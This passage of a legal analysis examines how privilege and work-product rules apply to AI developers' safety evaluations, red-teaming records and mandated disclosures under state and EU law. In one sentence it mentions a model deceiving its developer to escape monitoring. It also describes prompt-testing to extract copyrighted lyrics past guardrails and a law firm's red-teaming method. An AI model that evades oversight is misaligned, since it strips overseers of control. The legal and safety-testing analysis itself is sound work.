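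The court contrasted this with *United States v. Frederick*, a 1999 decision about a lawyer who prepared his clients' tax returns while they were under investigation. His worksheets were unprotected because preparing a return is easy to separate from preparing for litigation, even when a lawyer prepares the return.

*Torf* could help a developer whose consultants fall outside attorney-client privilege. Torf gathered new data, as the engineers in *Phelps Dodge* did when they sampled the soil, but the work-product rule did not require him to be a lawyer's interpreter. The decision doesn't cover tests run before an incident, though. Ponderosa brought in McCreedy and Torf because it was under investigation, whereas a developer hires red-teamers because it has built a model. A standing duty to evaluate every new model looks more like the duty to file a tax return than like an investigator's demand.

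Appeals courts may also disagree about legally required reports. The Ninth Circuit relied on a 1980 decision protecting material that lawyers had compiled for state campaign-finance reports after their client received a grand jury subpoena. Leval had doubted that decision in a footnote to *Adlman*, because a company arguably prepares a required report to comply with the law rather than because of litigation.

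The Massachusetts high court distinguished routine from exceptional work in *Attorney General v. Facebook* (2021). In 2018, after reports that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an app, Facebook hired the law firm Gibson Dunn to lead a review of other apps that might have misused data. The state's attorney general, who was investigating Facebook, demanded information from the review, including the identities of suspect apps and their developers. The trial judge refused work-product protection. The high court disagreed, holding that the review was distinct from Facebook's existing programme for enforcing its app rules and that Facebook had undertaken it in anticipation of litigation.

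Facebook still could not withhold everything, because the court held that the attorney general had shown a substantial need for the factual work product. It sent the case back so that the trial judge could separate facts from opinions. Similarly, even an AI developer whose lawyers lead a review after a scandal may be able to protect the lawyers' assessments but not the list of what the company found.

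In 2020, a federal court in Virginia rejected Capital One's claim that work-product protection covered a report on its data breach (*In re Capital One*). The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, for help in responding to breaches. After a hacker took data on about 100 million people in the United States, the bank's outside law firm signed an agreement for Mandiant to do essentially the same work under the lawyers' direction. The court concluded that the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons even without the lawsuits. Capital One had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. A developer that already had a contract with a red-teaming firm would face the same difficulty if its lawyers took over the contract after an accident.

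In the hypothetical, the illnesses would put the developer in roughly the position FirstEnergy was in when it hired its investigators, because lawsuits would be a realistic prospect. If the general counsel had the biology prompts rerun to prepare the company's defense, the results would probably be fact work product, but a rerun to repair the model would still produce ordinary business records.

The plaintiffs could then try to show substantial need. They would already have the transcripts of the original tests, which a judge might consider a good enough substitute. Their argument would be stronger if the lawyers had tested something different, such as the released model with the safeguards that were in place when the man used it. If the developer had since replaced that model, nobody outside the company could repeat the test. In *Torf*, the magistrate judge rejected a similar argument, finding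 that the government had not shown substantial need. The Ninth Circuit declined to consider the point because the government had not raised it before the district judge.

### Tests run for a lawsuit

The courts that have ruled on testing AI models for litigation were considering tests by people suing the developers. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their copyrighted books. They attached to their complaint an exhibit of prompts asking ChatGPT to summarise the books, with its answers, according to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026). OpenAI asked for the rest of their tests, including those that had not supported their claims, and for the account settings. Bloomberg Law reports that OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of presenting only "cherry-picked results".

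In June 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman sided with OpenAI against the authors suing it. He thought the settings and failed tests from their testing of ChatGPT were closer to facts than to a lawyer's opinions, and that the authors had waived protection by putting their successful tests in the complaint. The authors argued that OpenAI could run its own tests. Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025) reports that Illman was not persuaded, because nobody could replicate the authors' tests without the exact settings and prompts.

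District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled him in August. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024) quotes her order, which described the prompts as "queries crafted by counsel" that showed how the authors' lawyers thought ChatGPT should be questioned. She treated the prompts, the failed results and the settings as opinion work product. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the lawyers' thinking was at issue or that its need was compelling. McGuireWoods notes that the authors had waived protection only for the tests they used in the complaint.

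Her reasoning applies better to the prompts than to the answers. A list of prompts can reveal which passages the lawyers thought would expose a problem with the model, but ChatGPT wrote the answers. An answer may still hint at its prompt, so a judge who wanted to protect the prompts would have some reason to protect both.

Anthropic made a similar request in a suit by music publishers who allege that it trained its Claude models on copyrighted song lyrics. The publishers had tested Claude before suing and handed over the 4,659 prompt-and-answer records they relied on. Anthropic wanted the remaining records too, arguing that the publishers could not claim that Claude produced lyrics easily if each success had taken hundreds of failed attempts.

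In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (N.D. Cal. 2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen agreed with *Tremblay* that the publishers' undisclosed prompts were work product. She found at least a limited waiver because the publishers had relied on some of the tests. But she denied Anthropic's request in May 2025 because it was much too broad, and left Anthropic free to ask for narrower material later.

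That waiver grew as the publishers' argument developed. They planned to show that Claude's guardrails did not work, partly with lyrics their investigators had obtained after Anthropic said the guardrails were in place. In November, the judge ordered the publishers to count their own tests within a set of 15,000 prompt-and-answer pairs and to disclose how many had produced lyrics and how many had not, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen Agrees with Anthropic* (2025).

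A month later she went further, writing that the publishers had put their investigation at issue and that "the need for effective cross-examination defines how far the waiver extends", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Allows Deposition of Anthropic CEO Amodei* (2025). The publishers had to produce every prompt and answer, successful or not, from the tests their investigators and client-witnesses ran after the suit began. They did not have to produce their attorneys' prompts or the tests from before the suit, according to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production* (2026).

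A developer defending the hypothetical injury suit could use these rulings too. Suppose its trial lawyers write 300 prompts modelled on the man's conversations, to see whether the released model would have refused. *Tremblay* supports treating those prompts as opinion work product. If the developer then has an expert tell the jury that the model refused most of them, the plaintiffs could cite *Concord* to demand the rest. Their need would also be greater than OpenAI's in *Tremblay*, because OpenAI had the model that the plaintiffs there had tested.

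Work-product protection may depend on who writes the prompts. Inside Class Actions' *The Discoverability of Artificial Intelligence Prompts* (2026) contrasts the protection for lawyers' prompts with *Heppner*, in which Judge Rakoff also refused work-product protection for the defendant's documents. Heppner had made them on his own initiative, and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. *Heppner* was a criminal case, and the civil rule is more generous on its face, since it covers documents that a party prepares for itself. A safety researcher who tests a model after a lawsuit begins would still be wise to get a written request from a lawyer.

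The *Concord* litigation also shows how a court treats records from a model's ordinary use. In the May 2025 order, Judge van Keulen required Anthropic to produce a random sample of 5 million prompts and answers from its Claude products. The two sides disagreed about the size of the sample. The judge let Anthropic mark the records confidential to protect its users' privacy. A court could likewise restrict who sees the biology transcripts in the hypothetical, even if the developer has no right to withhold them.

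### California's work-product rule

If the injured people sued in a California state court, a different rule, in the state's Code of Civil Procedure, would protect an attorney's work product. A writing that reflects a lawyer's impressions, conclusions, opinions, legal research or theories is not discoverable under any circumstances. A court can order disclosure of other work product if withholding it would unfairly prejudice the other side or cause an injustice.

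California does not require a lawyer to have expected litigation for work-product protection to apply. Its courts have applied the protection to work that lawyers do in a non-litigation capacity, so the in-house lawyer in the hypothetical would not have to show that she foresaw a particular suit when she wrote her liability memo.

The rule is also narrower because it protects the work of lawyers and the people who help them, not the client's own work. The safety team's report to the release committee is not a lawyer's work. A federal court hearing the same injury claim would apply Rule 26(b)(3), under which the developer could at least argue that its scientists wrote the report because of expected lawsuits, even if no lawyer had asked for it. The choice of court could therefore determine whether the developer can make that argument.

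### The six documents as work product

The table applies the federal test to the six documents as the hypothetical developer made them. The last column covers a scenario in which the developer's lawyers ordered a similar document after people fell ill, to help defend the company.

| Document | Made before release | Made for the lawyers after the illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Test protocol | Produce | Probably withhold, especially if lawyers chose what to test |
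| Transcripts and scores | Produce | Withhold unless the plaintiffs show substantial need |
| Contractor's report | Produce | Probably withhold opinions about the case, and withhold data unless the plaintiffs show substantial need |
| Capability report | Produce | Withhold, unless executives would have needed much the same report to repair the model |
| Slack thread | Produce, apart from any analysis of expected lawsuits | Withhold messages about defending the claims, but produce messages about repairs |
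| Liability memo | Uncertain as work product, though privilege should cover it | Withhold |

Work-product protection for the Slack messages depends on whether they were prepared in anticipation of litigation, which is a different question from the one Judge Wang asked about privilege. A product manager's remark that "we'll get sued for this" is not work product, because the company was using the thread to decide on a release date. If two researchers used the thread after the illnesses to prepare a chronology for the defence lawyers, the developer could claim work-product protection for their messages even though neither was asking for legal advice.

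It is uncertain whether the liability memo would be protected, because nobody had threatened to sue the developer when the lawyer wrote it. The publisher in Leval's example knew who might sue and why. The developer could cite a 1987 decision, which Leval discussed with approval, that protected an assessment IRS lawyers made of an auditing method's legal risks before the agency adopted the method. But those lawyers were analysing expected challenges to a specific programme, and a memo about any harm that any user might cause is less specific.

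The developer would usually not need to settle that question, because attorney-client privilege should protect the memo. Work product would matter if the developer had shown the memo to someone outside the privilege, such as an insurer deciding whether to cover the new model. In a similar example from Leval, a bank asks a borrower for its lawyers' view of an important lawsuit before deciding how much to lend. He thought the borrower's opponent should not get the lawyers' assessment just because the bank had a good reason to see it.

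## How much do disclosure laws and published safety reports leave to protect?

The plaintiffs in the hypothetical would have some evidence before they sued. California requires large AI developers to publish summaries of their safety evaluations, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union's regulator can ask for far more. None of the three state laws contains a rule on attorney-client privilege or work product, so documents that courts would protect today remain protected. But the laws make developers create records that are hard to present as confidential or as legal work, and a developer that publishes or reports privileged material may waive the privilege.

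### What three states require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. Its heavier duties apply to companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these companies to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it reviews its assessments before release. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

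With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under the framework. It can put all of this in its system card.

State officials receive some reports that the public does not. About every three months, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. It also has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger. A test result showing that a model can help make a weapon is not an incident under the act's definition. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can be one, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Even the illnesses in the hypothetical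 might not qualify, because the definition ties harm to a catastrophic risk, and only several people fell ill.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment brought the law closer to California's, partly by adopting the same $500 million threshold. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have made large developers record specific tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat them. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops that duty and requires much the same summaries as California. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72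 hours and lets a new office in the state's financial regulator consider further reporting and publication requirements, so New York could require more without a new statute.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which goes further than the other two laws by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to set a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models operate in all three states.

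Only a state's attorney general can sue for penalties under these laws. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations, and both rule out private suits under their acts. Injured people could still offer a developer's framework and system card as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

### Summaries, raw results and the Illinois auditor

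The three states' laws require summaries and short reports, and none gives officials an express right to inspect raw test results on demand. In the hypothetical, the system card would have to summarise what the capability report found about catastrophic risk and say how far the biologists were involved. The developer would not have to publish or submit the protocol, the transcripts, the biologists' report, the Slack thread or the liability memo. But the plaintiffs would learn from the system card that an outside contractor's report probably exists, and they could ask for it in discovery.

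An Illinois auditor could see much more. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor checks whether the developer substantially complied with the act, including whether it followed its own framework. That would be difficult without reading at least some transcripts and the capability report.

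The developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, make no copies or notes, and maintain confidentiality. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to write such terms into the auditor's contract well in advance. These controls protect trade secrets, confidential business information, security and public safety. The act has no matching provision for privileged documents.

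The developer could reasonably refuse to show the auditor its liability memo, because an auditor can judge compliance without knowing what the developer might owe in a lawsuit. It would have more trouble withholding an evaluation that its framework required. If its lawyers had ordered that evaluation and the developer claimed privilege over all of it, the auditor might be unable to confirm that the developer had followed its framework. The developer would then have to either show the auditor the evaluation or risk an adverse audit report, and it must publish a redacted copy of that report.

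### Redaction and public-records rules

All three states let a developer redact a published document to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. None of them lists privilege as a ground for redaction. A developer might argue that it is withholding privileged advice to comply with another law, but that ground fits badly because privilege usually allows a client to keep advice secret without requiring it to. The omission may rarely matter, since the developer writes the summaries itself and can leave out its lawyers' advice.

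Plaintiffs can still request information that a developer redacts from its public reports. If the system card omits the laboratory step that the model corrected because the details could help somebody make a weapon, the developer must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The plaintiffs in the hypothetical sue within about a year, so they could request the material while the law still requires the company to keep it.

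The exemptions from public-records laws also don't limit discovery. A newspaper can't use California's Public Records Act to get a developer's incident report from the state, but the developer can't rely on that exemption to withhold its own copy from a plaintiff.

A developer's lawyers would probably point to a clause in all three acts under which the new duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and could argue that privilege is such a right. The clause reads more naturally as protecting other people's claims against developers. But the developer may not need it, because courts generally expect a legislature to be clear when it means to abolish an established privilege, and none of these acts comes close to saying so.

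### When the law requires the test

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so any test the developer commits to in that framework becomes a legal duty, even though the statute itself lists no required tests.

That helps the developer protect some advice. In the Vioxx litigation, Rice did not count interpreting a company's own rules as legal advice. A lawyer who tells the safety team whether a score crosses a threshold is now interpreting more than those rules, so in California her answer has a better claim to privilege than it would have had in 2025. The same is true of her view on whether a draft system card is complete.

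The same duty makes the test itself harder to protect, because the company can no longer plausibly say it tested only to get legal advice. *Kellogg* leaves some room for a privilege claim over a legally required test, but the drafting committee's note on Rule 26 counts against work-product protection. Houston Harbaugh similarly argues that as regulations push employers towards routine bias audits, plaintiffs can more easily argue that an audit was ordinary business.

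Hospitals have already fought over whether they can protect legally required records by placing them in a confidential reporting system. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created a privilege for information that hospitals collect to report confidentially to patient safety organisations, which study medical errors. Congress wanted hospitals to be able to examine their mistakes without handing evidence to people who sue them. The privilege does not cover information that a hospital collects or keeps separately from that system.

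In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the estate of a woman who had died after spinal surgery in Kentucky sought the hospital's report on the incident, which the hospital had created within its patient-safety system. A divided Kentucky Supreme Court held that the federal patient-safety privilege did not protect information that state regulations required hospitals to record in incident reports, even if a hospital recorded it elsewhere. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the same court softened the rule, allowing a hospital that met its state reporting duties to keep its separate patient-safety analysis private.

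The Florida Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017). Florida's constitution gives patients a right to records of adverse medical incidents, and state law requires hospitals to make such records. When the family of a woman who had suffered a severe neurological injury asked for them, the hospital claimed the federal privilege over the reports in its patient-safety system. The court held that the privilege did not cover reports required by state law.

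AI developers face different statutory text. The hospitals lost partly because the 2005 act excludes records that exist for other purposes, whereas attorney-client privilege depends on why people communicated. SB 53 also doesn't require a detailed report of each test, while Florida's law requires one for each incident. The comparison is still useful because both courts objected to a company claiming privilege over a record it owed to the state when that privilege existed for something else. A developer that sent its framework evaluations only to its lawyers would invite the same objection. It would have a stronger claim if it kept an ordinary record of each evaluation and claimed privilege only for the lawyers' separate analysis, much as the Kentucky court allowed in *Clouse*.

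### What a system card waives

Publishing a system card normally waives no privilege, because the card summarises ordinary business tests that were never privileged. Waiver becomes an issue only if the developer publishes something from a privileged test or describes what its lawyers concluded.

Eichen and colleagues warn that publishing even a summary of a privileged report risks waiving privilege over the findings behind it. They expect a court to ask whether the company disclosed the material to gain an advantage, whether it released only the favourable parts, and how much detail it gave away. They advise disclosing as little as possible from the lawyers' tests, and ideally nothing. When they wrote, no American state required large developers to publish the results of catastrophic-risk assessments. California now does, so a large developer there can't follow that advice for assessments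 it conducts under its framework.

The case law on publication is a little more reassuring. After Claus von Bülow was acquitted of trying to murder his wife, his lawyer, Alan Dershowitz, published a book about the case with his client's agreement. Her children from an earlier marriage, who were suing von Bülow on her behalf, argued that the book waived privilege for all related conversations between lawyer and client. In *In re von Bulow* (1987), the Second Circuit held that it waived privilege only for the conversations it revealed. Von Bülow had not used those conversations in court, so withholding the rest did not put his opponents at a disadvantage.

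A system card resembles the book, as long as the developer does not rely on it at trial. Judge Beeler treated Workday's public fact sheet in much the same way.

SB 53 creates another way to lose privilege. It bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. If the attorney general sues over a reassuring sentence in the system card, and the developer answers that it believed the sentence was accurate because its lawyers had approved it, the developer will have to reveal their advice.

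A defence can put privilege at risk even if it doesn't mention lawyers. In *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991), a corporate raider on trial for securities fraud wanted to testify that he had believed his financing arrangements were legal. The Second Circuit held that this testimony would open his conversations with his lawyers to disclosure, because they bore directly on what he believed. A developer would be safer defending the sentence by producing its test results.

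### Telling the government and nobody else

A developer might prefer to show a sensitive report to officials in confidence and withhold it from everyone else. Lawyers call this selective waiver, and nearly every federal appeals court to consider it has rejected it.

*In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) arose from a dispute over the rights to Superman. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer and film producer, represented the heirs of the character's creators against D.C. Comics. A lawyer who had worked for him copied his files and sent them to the company. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate the theft. When they wanted to see the files, he obtained a grand jury subpoena for them and a letter promising that the prosecutors would not share them outside the government except where their work required it. He then gave the prosecutors the files, and D.C. Comics demanded them too.

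The Ninth Circuit held that Toberoff had waived the privilege. It reasoned that selective waiver would encourage people to be frank with the government, not with their lawyers. The prosecutors' promise of confidentiality did not preserve the privilege. Only the Eighth Circuit had accepted selective waiver, in a 1978 decision. A person who produces privileged documents only because the law forces him to does not ordinarily waive the privilege, but the Ninth Circuit found no compulsion because Toberoff had asked for the subpoena and had not objected to it.

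An AI developer would face the same waiver problem with any voluntary disclosure. According to Latham & Watkins, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models. A company that submits privileged test results to that review cannot claim it was compelled to do so. When a regulator demands privileged material, the company should object before producing it. A California state court would apply the state's own statute, under which a client waives the privilege by disclosing a significant part of a communication without coercion. In *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004), a California appeals court found that a company had waived the privilege by sharing its lawyers' report with federal investigators, despite a confidentiality agreement.

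If a developer gives the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation a privileged report on biological risk, it probably waives privilege over that report. Federal Rule of Evidence 502(a) only restricts how far the waiver extends to the lawyers' other papers on the subject. The committee that drafted the rule intended a wider waiver for unusual cases in which a party presents the evidence selectively and misleadingly.

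Rule 502(a) does not apply to a report that a developer sends to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's financial regulator, the Illinois attorney general or the European Commission, because none of them is a U.S. federal agency. Courts would have to decide how far the waiver extends under other law, so a developer can predict the consequences of a federal filing better than those of a state one.

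Work-product protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege, but disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one, waives it. A state attorney general who can sue the developer for penalties is a potential adversary. An Illinois auditor is harder to classify. FirstEnergy kept work-product protection after sharing documents with its accountants, but an Illinois auditor must describe material departures from the act in a report that the developer publishes. A plaintiff could argue that anything the auditor reads may reach the developer's opponents.

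### Statutes that promise no waiver

Legislatures can let an organization give privileged material to the government without waiving the privilege against anyone else, and they sometimes do. A federal banking statute protects banks this way when they give such material to their supervisors. The Colorado General Assembly has drafted a similar protection for state bodies that make disclosures to the state auditor.

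Colorado's 2024 AI law, which dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, had a similar clause. It let the attorney general demand developers' documentation but provided that disclosure did not waive attorney-client privilege or work-product protection. The law never took effect. The governor signed its replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

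Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that, under the new act, companies using AI to make decisions no longer have to carry out impact assessments or report algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), developers give the businesses that use their tools documents that include a description of known risks and limits. The documents may take a form that protects trade secrets and any information that state or federal law protects from disclosure, which is broad enough to cover privileged advice. However, the sections on developers' and deployers' disclosures don't guarantee that a disclosure preserves privilege or work-product protection.

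According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the attorney general still enforces the act, and companies must keep compliance records for at least three years. A developer should therefore not rely on the old clause in a Colorado investigation. The act covers tools that influence decisions about people's jobs, homes, loans, insurance and similar matters, so it has little bearing on a biology evaluation.

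### Employees who report a danger

The safety researchers who run an evaluation can also report what they know to the authorities. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a policy or contract to stop them from giving information to the attorney general or a federal authority, or punish them for doing so. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act.

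Illinois has nearly the same rule and adds its emergency management agency to the list of recipients. New York's amended AI law has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects some employees who report dangers to public health or safety.

These provisions make no exception for privileged information, and they don't expressly allow an employee to reveal legal advice. A researcher who met the conditions could tell the attorney general that the model had corrected a failed laboratory step, and the developer could not stop her by marking the transcript "privileged". It is less clear that the act would protect her if she also sent the liability memo. The Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower rules are more explicit and generally exclude tips that come from privileged communications.

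If she did send the memo, the company would have a good argument that the privilege survived. The Supreme Court held in *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985) that a corporation's management controls its privilege, so an employee acting against the company's wishes ordinarily cannot waive it. The company would need to ask for the memo back promptly. Even if the attorney general returned it, he would still know what it revealed about the tests and could pursue those facts by other means.

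SB 53 also requires a large developer to let these employees raise concerns anonymously within the company. The developer must update the employee monthly on its investigation and tell officers and directors, except anyone accused, about the complaints and responses every quarter. Such an inquiry resembles KBR's internal investigation more closely than any capability evaluation does, because someone has alleged a violation, the law requires the company to respond, and the company needs to know whether it broke the law. If the company's lawyers lead the inquiry, *Kellogg* would support a claim of privilege over the interviews, but the evaluation that prompted the complaint would gain no added protection.

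### Congress

Congressional committees don't consider themselves bound by attorney-client privilege. They treat it as a rule that courts developed for lawsuits, so a committee chair decides whether to accept a claim. Committees often accept well-supported claims, partly to avoid a dispute. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court remarked that recipients of congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep common-law privileges, including for communications with their lawyers. That remark was not necessary to the decision, and committees can still press a witness who claims privilege.

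In 1998 the House Commerce Committee used a subpoena to obtain about 39,000 documents over which tobacco companies had claimed privilege in litigation, and then put them on the internet. A developer that received such a subpoena would want to object in writing, explain each claim of privilege and produce privileged material only under a real threat of contempt. If it gave in easily, a court might later treat the disclosure as voluntary, as the Ninth Circuit treated Toberoff's. The question would hardly arise for the transcripts and the capability report, which are probably not privileged.

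### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires more than summaries. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. If the model poses a "systemic risk", which the act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the company must also carry out and document adversarial tests and report serious incidents. The Commission can request any further information it needs to check compliance, and can conduct its own evaluations of the model. The act set August 2, 2026, as the date from which the Commission could fine these companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

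In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how a company can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Under its safety chapter, a developer sends the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report describes the evaluations and their results and includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more, while the public gets at most a summary. The developer in the hypothetical would have to send the office part of its biology transcripts, even though California would require only a summary of the results. Injured Americans who sued later could ask the developer for its copy of the whole submission.

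European law also protects communications with a narrower range of lawyers. In *AM&S Europe v Commission* (1982), the EU's Court of Justice held that privilege in competition investigations covers communications made for the client's defence with independent lawyers entitled to practise in a member state. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010), the court considered emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer that Commission officials had copied during a raid in Britain. Although the lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar and Dutch law protected his independence, the court refused to protect the emails, reasoning that an employee depends economically on the company and cannot be as independent as an outside lawyer.

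The AI Act has no rule on whether a company may withhold lawyers' communications from the AI Office, and it leaves the procedural safeguards for fines to rules that the Commission adopts. No court is known to have decided whether *Akzo* governs these requests. *Akzo* seems the most likely starting point, since the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also ran the *Akzo* investigation, and the Court of Justice based its rulings on general principles of EU law. A 2024 tax case from Luxembourg gives companies some room to argue for wider protection. The Court of Justice held that the EU's charter of rights strongly protects legal consultations with a lawyer in any area of law, but that case concerned an outside law firm.

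If *Akzo* does apply, the liability memo would lose the strong protection it has in the United States, because an in-house lawyer wrote it. A memo from an American law firm would also be unprotected unless its author was entitled to practise in Europe. An evaluation that served both the lawyers and the release committee would have an even weaker claim to protection, because the EU's General Court held at an earlier stage of the *Akzo* case that preparatory documents are protected only if a company drew them up exclusively to seek advice from an independent lawyer.

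The AI Office would have little reason to ask for the liability memo, since it could find the answers to most of its questions in the evaluations. If it did ask, the developer should object before handing the memo over, so that it could tell an American court that it had not disclosed it willingly.

### What each law leaves to withhold

The table shows what a developer could withhold from the recipients named in each row. A plaintiff may still get much of the same material in discovery.

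| Law or body | What the developer must disclose | What it can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publishes its framework and summaries of assessments and results; sends the state summaries on internal use and incident reports | Raw transcripts, full reports and legal advice; redacts trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same, with a 72-hour deadline for incidents | The same as in California, unless the state adopts rules that require more |
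| Illinois SB 315, public and state officials | Publishes summaries and, from 2028, a redacted audit report | The same as in California, and the redacted parts of the audit report |
| Illinois SB 315, auditor, from 2028 | Gives access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit | Legal advice that the audit does not need; probably not the evaluations that its framework requires |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from 2027 | Gives business customers documents on uses, known risks and limits | Trade secrets and information that other law protects, which should include privileged advice |
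| EU AI Act and code of practice | Gives the AI Office evaluation results, sample transcripts and further information on request | Probably advice from independent lawyers entitled to practise in the EU; in-house advice is doubtful |
| US congressional subpoena | Produces whatever the committee demands | Privileged material, if the committee accepts the claim or a court upholds it |

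## Could a developer run separate privileged tests, and at what cost?

Plaintiffs can obtain most of a developer's ordinary safety records, so the developer's lawyers might run separate tests and claim privilege only over those. This approach, called two-track testing, is modeled on a retailer's response to a data breach. It can work for some subjects, but the developer can do little with the private results except get legal advice on them.

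### Target's two investigations

Hackers stole customer data from the American retailer Target in late 2013. Target conducted an ordinary investigation of the breach, and a Verizon team investigated for the credit card brands. Target's outside lawyers engaged a second Verizon team to help them give legal advice. In early January 2014, after customers had filed class actions, Target also set up a task force to inform its lawyers. JD Supra's *Is Your Privilege On Target?* adds that the chief legal officer co-chaired the task force. The two Verizon teams did not discuss the substance of the lawyers' investigation with each other.

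Financial institutions suing Target challenged 370 entries on its privilege log, arguing that the company would have had to investigate and fix the breach anyway to keep its customers and prevent another one. In October 2015, after reading a sample of the disputed documents, Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Keyes ruled mostly for Target in *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota). He accepted the chief legal officer's declaration that the task force concentrated on informing the lawyers and "not on remediation of the breach". But he made Target produce the chief executive's email updates to the board, which described the company's business interests and contained no legal advice.

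An AI developer would have to be careful in relying on this ruling. Target was already being sued when it set up the task force, whereas a developer testing an unreleased model usually is not. Keyes also limited his ruling to the entries he had read. And when he declined to order the release of some work-product emails, he noted that the plaintiffs could learn how the breach happened from other material, including the first Verizon team's report. A developer that ran only the private tests would not have a full set of ordinary records to hand over, as Target did.

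### How the two tracks would run

Eichen and colleagues recommend copying Target's arrangement for red-teaming. Put together, their advice and Target's practice would look something like this:

1. The safety team carries on with its ordinary tests. It writes the protocol, hires contractors and reports to the release committee, on the assumption that a plaintiff may one day read all of it.
2. The company's outside law firm engages testers for the second track, from a vendor that did none of the ordinary testing. Better still, in Eichen and colleagues' view, the outside lawyers do the testing themselves.
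3. The engagement letter sets out the legal question. The lawyers choose the situations to test and write or approve the prompts.
4. The testers report to the lawyers, link each finding to a possible legal consequence, and leave general performance to the other track. The lawyers record how they relied on the findings.
5. The lawyers advise the few employees who deal with the legal risk, keep a list of who received the advice, and tell them not to pass it on.

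Workday met much the same conditions to protect its bias tests. The paperwork only helps if it accurately describes the arrangement. Capital One failed to protect its security firm's report because its lawyers had re-engaged a firm that already worked for the bank, and the work itself had changed little. Even with an engagement letter, courts often refuse to treat an expert who gathers new data as a lawyer's interpreter. Lawyers can avoid most of that problem by writing the prompts and questioning the model themselves, if they know enough to ask the right questions.

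### Legal red-teaming as a service

DLA Piper sells testing of this kind. According to its *Addressing legal risks in GenAI* (2024), the firm's lawyers list the legal risks a product might create, its data scientists help list the ways people might use the product, and the team writes questions for each combination of risk and use. For a medical chatbot, one risk is practising medicine without a licence and one use is asking about treatment, so the test question asks which drug the chatbot would recommend for a child's fever if it were the user's doctor. Lawyers then question the system, which the firm calls "deposing the model". Software generates many more variants of the questions and scores the answers, and lawyers check a sample of the scores. The firm says the automated stage is done at its lawyers' direction "under privilege".

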